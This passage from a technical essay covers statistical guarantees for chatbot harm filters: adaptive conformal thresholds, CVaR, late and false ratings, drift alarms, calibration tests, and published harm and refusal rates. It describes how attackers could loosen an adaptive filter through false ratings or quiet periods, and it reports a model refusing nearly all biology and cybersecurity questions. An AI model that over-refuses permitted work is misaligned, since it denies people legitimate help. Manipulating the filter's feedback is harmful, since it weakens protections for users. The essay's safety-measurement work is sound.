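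Chen and colleagues attribute the slower 1/√T rate to nonlinearity. I think it's more accurate to attribute it to learning the cut-off, since a fixed cut-off keeps the CVaR within the limit at the faster rate. They didn't compare fixed and learned cut-offs.

### The toxicity experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the method on outputs from Llama 3.2 3B, with the same prompt collection and simulated human ratings as in their 2025 experiment. The target was α = 0.1, with β from 0.75 to 0.9.

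To simulate changing conditions, they sorted each prompt's candidate responses by automated score and drew a rank at random. They used three sampling regimes:

- In the uniform regime, every rank was equally likely throughout.
- In the adversarial regime, the draws moved gradually towards the most toxic responses.
- In the adversarial-jump regime, the draws moved the same way, but with sudden spikes and dips.

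At the most extreme setting, the average draw was about five sixths of the way up the ranking.

The realised CVaR settled near 0.1 in all three regimes, but more slowly and with larger swings in the two adversarial ones. The threshold stayed fairly stable in the uniform regime and fell substantially in the other two. The realised CVaR was much better than the theorem guarantees, which suggests that the worst-case constant is very loose for data like these.

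The CVaR of the fixed L-statistic filter, the baseline, stayed well below the target in every regime, so the experiment showed that this filter was over-cautious. The paper gives no refusal rates, so it's unclear how many more useful answers the adaptive filter let through.

The simulated attack was also easy for a fixed filter to handle, because it favoured responses with high automated scores, which the filter blocks. A harder test would use an attack that increasingly favours responses that people find harmful but the scorer rates as safe. A fixed threshold would let more and more of these through, while an adaptive one would tighten as the human ratings came in.

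Better evidence that fixed thresholds can become unsafe comes from *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which tested language models on tasks such as trivia questions, with data that drifted over time. A fixed threshold exceeded its risk limit in 15 of 25 configurations, and an adaptive one did so in 1 of 25. The test measured average error, not the harm tail.

### Missing, late and false ratings

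Chen and colleagues' method requires a human rating in every round, which is impossible for a chatbot with a million outputs a day. The operator could use automated scores instead, but the guarantee would then apply only to those scores, not to human ratings.

Another option is to rate a random sample. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends online calibration to labels that arrive only with some probability in each round. A standard correction divides each update by that probability. If people rate 1% of outputs, each rating counts 100 times as much, so γ has to be about 100 times smaller to avoid large swings, and the filter reacts about 100 times more slowly. The sample also has to be unpredictable, or attackers could save their prompts for rounds that nobody rates.

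Ratings often arrive late as well. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) proves that a delay of up to d rounds adds at most d/T to the gap between average risk and its target after T rounds. If a chatbot has 10,000 rated rounds a day and ratings take a day to arrive, the delay adds at most 0.01 after 100 days. For CVaR at β = 0.85 with a cut-off of 0, the operator has to divide this bound by 0.15, which gives 0.067.

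Wang and Simeone also consider annotators who can keep only K cases open at a time, so that some ratings never arrive. Their method chooses at random which cases to follow and gives extra weight to the ratings it receives. The gap shrinks in proportion to (d/T)^(K/(K + 1)). With T = 100d, and ignoring constants, this is 0.1 for one open case, 0.025 for four, and 0.01 with no limit. A small team could therefore be nearly as good as a large one. However, the result is for average risk, and nobody appears to have extended it to a learned CVaR cut-off.

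False ratings are more dangerous because the rule controls the harm that people report. If raters miss half of the harmful outputs, the true harm rate can settle at twice the target. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) proves that the resulting bias depends largely on the imbalance between false reports of failure and false reports of success.

Even random rating errors make the filter too strict when harmful outputs are rare, because most of the errors are harmless outputs rated as harmful. Suppose the target is a 10% harm rate and 5% of yes-or-no ratings are wrong. The filter then tightens until the true rate is only 5.6%. If 10% of ratings are wrong, the reported rate is already 10% when no output is harmful, so the filter drives the true rate towards zero by refusing almost everything. In an image-classification test, Wang and colleagues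 also found that random errors made the predictions far too cautious.

One of their remedies is to ignore reports that can't be true, such as any report of harm when λ is below zero and the chatbot refuses everything. This stops the threshold from drifting further out of range, but it doesn't correct false reports while λ is in its normal range. Operators who rely on users' complaints are particularly exposed to false reports, because attackers can mark harmful answers as fine to loosen the filter, and pranksters can flag harmless answers to shut the chatbot down. Ratings of randomly chosen outputs by trained staff are much harder to manipulate.

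### Harm that has already happened

A filter can meet a long-run average target and still be useless. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives the example of a rule that ignores the data. To produce prediction intervals that are right 90% of the time, the rule gives the widest possible interval in the first 90% of rounds and an interval of zero width in the rest. A chatbot following an equivalent rule over ten days would refuse every request for the first nine days and answer every request on the tenth. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) also stresses that long-run coverage doesn't ensure reliability at any particular time.

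The adaptive filter is far better than this because it responds to harm, but its guarantee also covers only the average over the whole run, not shorter periods. Over 10,000 rounds, a CVaR of 0.1 at β = 0.85 allows 150 outputs that score 1 if all others score 0, and all 150 could occur in one afternoon. Later refusals would lower the average but would not undo any harm to the people who received those outputs.

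The rule also treats α as a target, not just a limit. It raises λ after every harmless output until something harmful gets through, so an attacker who waits for a month without harmful outputs will find the filter loose.

The operator can prevent this by never letting λ rise above the threshold certified before deployment. The cap can only lower λ, so the long-run bound still holds. If the prompts haven't changed, the original certificate holds too, because a stricter filter can't raise the worst rating among the outputs that pass. However, the cap rules out the extra answers a looser filter would have allowed, which were the main benefit in the toxicity experiment.

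### When to stop and recalibrate

The operator should recalibrate before any planned change, as the last section explained, rather than rely on the adaptive filter to correct the threshold afterwards. For unplanned changes, the operator needs an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that such an alarm should ignore harmless changes, and that checking it continuously shouldn't lead to more false alarms. Their method computes an upper bound on the risk at calibration and a lower bound on the average risk since deployment, which is valid at all times simultaneously. The alarm sounds when the deployment bound exceeds the calibration bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

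In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the need for human labels by adding automated ones and correcting their bias, much as QuEst does. They tested this on a small language model that answered exam-style questions, with one true label and 15 automated labels per step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average risk passed the allowed level at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 with only the true labels. When GPT-4.1 was the labeller, the alarm came at about step 450.

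Even the best of these alarms came 170 steps late, and the general setting allowed a false alarm in up to 25% of deployments. A stricter setting would be slower. A long quiet period also delays the alarm, because it tracks the average since deployment. Suppose the risk suddenly rises by 0.2 and the tolerance is 0.05. After 200 normal steps, the average passes the tolerance within 67 more steps, but after 10,000 normal steps it takes more than 3,300. To limit this delay, the operator can restart the average periodically, such as every week, and divide the allowed false-alarm probability among the restarts.

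An adaptive filter can hide a problem from this kind of alarm because it keeps harm near the target by refusing more, so the operator should also watch λ and the refusal rate. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* applied some thresholds to new datasets on which the models' basic error rates were 40% to 84%, against a limit of 10%. Adaptive and fixed thresholds both exceeded the limit on answered questions in 14 of 16 runs, and in the runs that met it, the models abstained on almost every question. When λ stays close to zero, further adjustment is pointless, and the operator has to improve the model or the scorer and then recalibrate.

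After even one output that could get somebody killed, the operator should switch to a stricter fallback at once, regardless of these averages. The operator should then find out how the output passed the filter and collect new calibration data before loosening the filter again.

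## Testing the calibrated system and stating the claim

After calibrating, the operator needs to check that the procedure fails as rarely as promised over many calibration sets. One trial can't show this, because a faulty procedure that fails 30% of the time instead of the promised 5% would still pass it 70% of the time.

### Repeating the calibration

To check the procedure, the operator usually splits a pool of scored prompts at random into a calibration part and a test part, runs the whole procedure on the calibration part, and records whether the risk on the test part exceeds α. The operator repeats this hundreds of times and compares the share of violations with δ. A run that certifies nothing satisfies the guarantee, but the operator should count such runs separately, because a procedure could avoid violations by never certifying anything.

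The share of splits in which the measured risk exceeds α can be larger than δ even when the procedure works, because the test set adds its own sampling error to that of the calibration set. Suppose an operator tunes a filter so tightly that its true risk exceeds α exactly 5% of the time. With 6,000 calibration prompts and 4,000 test prompts, the measured risk would exceed α in about 15% of splits. With 60,000 test prompts, the figure would be about 6%.

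If outputs are easy to score in bulk, the operator can remove the test noise and the overlap between splits by scoring a very large pool, say 200,000 outputs, and treating it as the whole population. The pool's risk is then known exactly. Each trial draws 6,000 outputs from the pool with replacement, calibrates on them, and compares the certified configuration's risk in the full pool with α. With 1,000 trials and a true failure rate of 5%, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 0.7 percentage points. This checks the statistics and the code, but not whether next month's prompts will resemble the pool.

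Jawad and colleagues ran the most relevant published check of this kind on CRISP, their adaptive prompt search, with δ = 0.10. They used 50 random splits of BIPIA, each with 360 attacks for certification and 120 for testing. No certified prompt exceeded its limit on test data, and the average miss rate was 0.09 at a limit of 0.20 and 0.15 at a limit of 0.30.

If the splits were independent and the procedure failed 10% of the time, the probability of seeing no violations in 50 splits would be only 0.5%. This is good evidence that the procedure is cautious, failing less often than δ allows. But an average miss rate of 0.09 is about four standard errors below the limit of 0.20 in a test with 120 attacks, so a version with a mistake in its correction for repeated testing might have passed too. The result is therefore weak evidence that the stated δ is accurate.

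In their main test, Jawad and colleagues also left out three BIPIA texts that the provider's content filter had rejected. Omitting three of 600 texts hardly matters in that test, but a provider's filter probably rejects the worst inputs most often. An operator testing for rare harms should therefore decide in advance how to count rejected inputs.

### What a test with 400 tail outputs can show

A single held-out test is also weaker evidence about the deployed configuration than its sample size suggests. In the 2025 filter experiment by Chen and colleagues, each split left 4,000 prompts for testing, but at β = 0.90 the CVaR depends on only the worst 400.

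Suppose 60 of those 400 outputs score 1 and all other outputs score 0. The CVaR on the test set is 60/400 = 0.15. The standard error of a CVaR estimate is approximately

√( (s² + β × (CVaR − VaR)²) / (n × (1 − β)) )

where s is the standard deviation of the scores within the tail and n × (1 − β) is the number of tail outputs. Here s² is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275 and the VaR is 0, so the standard error is √((0.1275 + 0.9 × 0.0225)/400), or 0.019. The second term is there because another sample would have a different number of severe outputs in its tail. An operator who simply divides s by the square root of 400 leaves this out and gets 0.018. The difference is small in this example but can be large when the tail scores are close together and far above the VaR.

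The 95% interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.19. A filter with a true CVaR of 0.17 would score 0.15 or less on such a test about 18% of the time, so an operator with a limit of 0.15 could mistake it for a safe one.

The noise grows quickly with β. The table keeps the same CVaR of 0.15, with tail scores of 0 or 1.

| β | Tail outputs among 4,000 | Standard error of the CVaR | Test outputs needed for a standard error of 0.01 |
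|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 | 0.019 | about 15,000 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 0.061 | about 150,000 |
| 0.999 | 4 | 0.19 | about 1.5 million |

With four tail outputs, the standard error is larger than the CVaR itself, and the normal approximation behind it no longer means much.

A held-out set is more useful if the operator computes an upper confidence bound from it instead of checking whether the estimate is below α. The operator has already chosen one configuration by then, so this bound needs no correction for the others on the list and amounts to a second certificate. An operator who plans to report the lower of the two bounds has to divide δ between them.

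### Costs beside harm

A chatbot that refuses every message meets any harm limit, and refusing only some messages can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers score 1 and the rest score 0, so its CVaR at 0.90 is 0.50. If the operator makes it refuse nine messages out of ten at random, only 0.5% of its responses score 1 and the CVaR drops to 0.05, but 5% of the answers it still gives score 1. The operator should therefore report the harm rate among answered messages alongside the rate among all messages.

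Refusals of harmless requests need their own test set, run with every filter used in deployment. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed requests on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that these safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. An overall rate like this can hide much higher rates on particular topics. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions and about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks.

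The measured loss of helpfulness depends on how the operator scores refusals. If a chatbot answers 80% of messages and refuses the rest, its average helpfulness could be 0.70 on the messages it answers but 0.56 overall if refusals count as zero. Vals AI published two sets of results for Fable 5, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure, which is a good practice to copy. For a filter that retries, the operator should also report how many outputs the system generates per message, including for the slowest 1% of messages.

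### What developers and evaluators publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has some of the most detailed harm rates that a developer has published. Anthropic tested harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, once through the API without a system prompt and once with the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. The table subtracts Anthropic's "harmless response rate" from 100% to show the share of harmful requests that a model helped with.

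| Model | Helped with harm, API | Helped with harm, claude.ai | Refused harmless requests, API | Refused harmless requests, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% ± 0.73 | 0.47% ± 0.08 | 0% | 0.34% ± 0.06 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% ± 0.16 | 1.46% ± 0.14 | 0.09% ± 0.02 | 0.47% ± 0.08 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% ± 0.15 | 0.80% ± 0.07 | 0.59% ± 0.05 | 1.54% ± 0.10 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% ± 0.21 | 0.46% ± 0.07 | 0.01% ± 0.01 | 0.59% ± 0.08 |

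For Fable 5.1, the system prompt reduced harmful help by a factor of eleven and raised refusals of harmless requests by about a third of a percentage point. Zollo and colleagues' Flan-T5 experiment didn't measure the drawbacks of safety instructions, and these figures suggest that on a recent model the drawbacks can be very small. They don't show whether the remaining answers became less useful. The tests also left out Anthropic's production filters, so the near-zero refusal rates don't reflect what a biologist using Fable 5 would have experienced.

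Anthropic reports these rates without the number of prompts, and the sample size can't be worked out from the intervals either. If the ± figures are 95% intervals for independent responses, the 0.73 would imply about 3,600 responses and the 0.08 in the next column about 28,000. The tests with long conversations clearly use small samples. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports appropriate behaviour in 69% ± 9 of conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, which would be consistent with about 100 conversations. A newer test of influence operations in the Fable 5.1 card has 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. If conversations from the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 160 conversations provide about as much information as 29 independent ones.

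The evaluations used to measure harmful outputs also change. Fable 5 on claude.ai helped with 1.49% of harmful requests in the July card and 0.46% in the September card. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging prompts, fixed jailbreaks and jailbreaks over several turns. None of the headings in its safety sections mentions a tail measure or a statistical guarantee.

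AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has the largest stated sample, with 24,000 prompts per language, half of them private for the official test (MLCommons, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*). Evaluator models identify the responses that break the rules. MLCommons grades a chatbot "Poor" if it has more than three times as many violations as a reference system, and "Fair" if it has more than 1.5 times as many. A good grade means relatively low risk, "not that it is risk free", according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good", and that every tested model did worse against jailbreaks.

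Neither Anthropic's harm rates nor AILuminate's grades include a tail measure or a guarantee of the kind this literature offers. Sample size doesn't explain the omission, because with 12,000 independent prompts, six or fewer violations would be enough to claim with 95% confidence that at most one response in 1,000 is a violation.

The harder problem is that the test prompts aren't a sample of the requests any deployed model receives. Experts write them to cover each kind of harm, and MLCommons says of its prompts that "they are not real prompts". A bound calculated from them would apply only to other prompts written in the same way, which is of little interest to a user. The operator of one chatbot can sample the prompts it receives, but a developer whose model runs in thousands of products has no single stream of prompts to sample.

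Another reason is that CVaR adds no information to the harm rate when every response scores 0 or 1. It is then just the harm rate divided by 1 − β (or 1, if that is smaller). For Fable 5.1 on the API, a harm rate of 5.33% would give a CVaR of 0.53 at β = 0.90. Developers would have to grade severity to learn more from a tail measure. Anthropic explains that its strict grading counted many responses that discouraged drug use but included practical details. In one of them, the model declined to give an injection dose and then described how to inject more safely. The published rate counts that response the same as a far more dangerous one.

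Developers may also be reluctant to publish a numerical limit that a court or a customer could hold them to, though this is a guess.

### A model statement

An operator with its own logs can make a much more specific claim. This one is for an invented pharmacy chain's chatbot:

> Customers sent our chatbot 1.2 million messages in September 2026. We drew 6,000 at random and ran ten configurations once on each, having fixed the configurations and the limit beforehand. For the configuration now in use, we are 95% confident that at most 1% of replies to such messages score above 0.5 for harm (a VaR limit with α = 0.5, β = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, corrected for ten configurations). Of its 6,000 replies, 36 scored above 0.5, and the corrected test allowed up to 40. The configuration is model M, snapshot of October 1, 2026, with system prompt 7, temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 and filter threshold 0.3. The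 system tries up to four replies, then refuses. Judge J, version 2, scored the replies. A score above 0.5 means that following the reply could cause an injury that needs treatment. Pharmacists checked 500 replies to new messages and found one that could cause such an injury but that the judge had not scored above 0.5. The chatbot refused 21 of 1,000 harmless questions and generated 1.2 replies per message on average. This claim does not cover deliberate attacks. It expires on January 31, 2027, or as soon as anyone changes the model, prompt, settings, filter or judge, opens the chatbot to new users, or finds that the mix of messages has shifted.

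Each detail closes off a misreading.

| If the operator leaves out | A reader could be misled because |
|---|---|
| The source of the prompts | the claim would seem to cover attackers, who may get harmful replies far more often |
| The decoding settings and retry cap | the operator might have tested at temperature 0, or might let the live system retry without limit |
| The judge | the bound of 0.91% on the judge's scores would pass for a bound on real harm, which could be as high as about 1.9% once the pharmacists' check is included |
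| n | 3 harmful replies in 500 is also 0.6%, but the corrected upper bound would be 2.2% |
| α | "99% of replies are safe" could refer to any score |
| β | the limit would seem to apply to every reply, when 1% of a month's messages is 12,000 |
| δ | with δ = 0.5 for a single configuration, 59 harmful replies would have been few enough to pass |
| The number of configurations | a configuration with 45 harmful replies would seem to pass, since the limit for one tested alone is 47 |

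The 1.9% adds the bound of 0.91% to a bound of 0.95% on what the judge misses, and holds with 90% confidence.

The model version and the expiry conditions matter because a product can change while keeping its name. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 helped with harmful requests 5.33% of the time, compared with 3.06% for Fable 5. Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, ten weeks after the 5.1 card, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Filters can change even when the version number doesn't. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two months after launch, Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The change probably helped many researchers, but a June certificate that named only "Claude Fable 5" would no longer have described the system in use.
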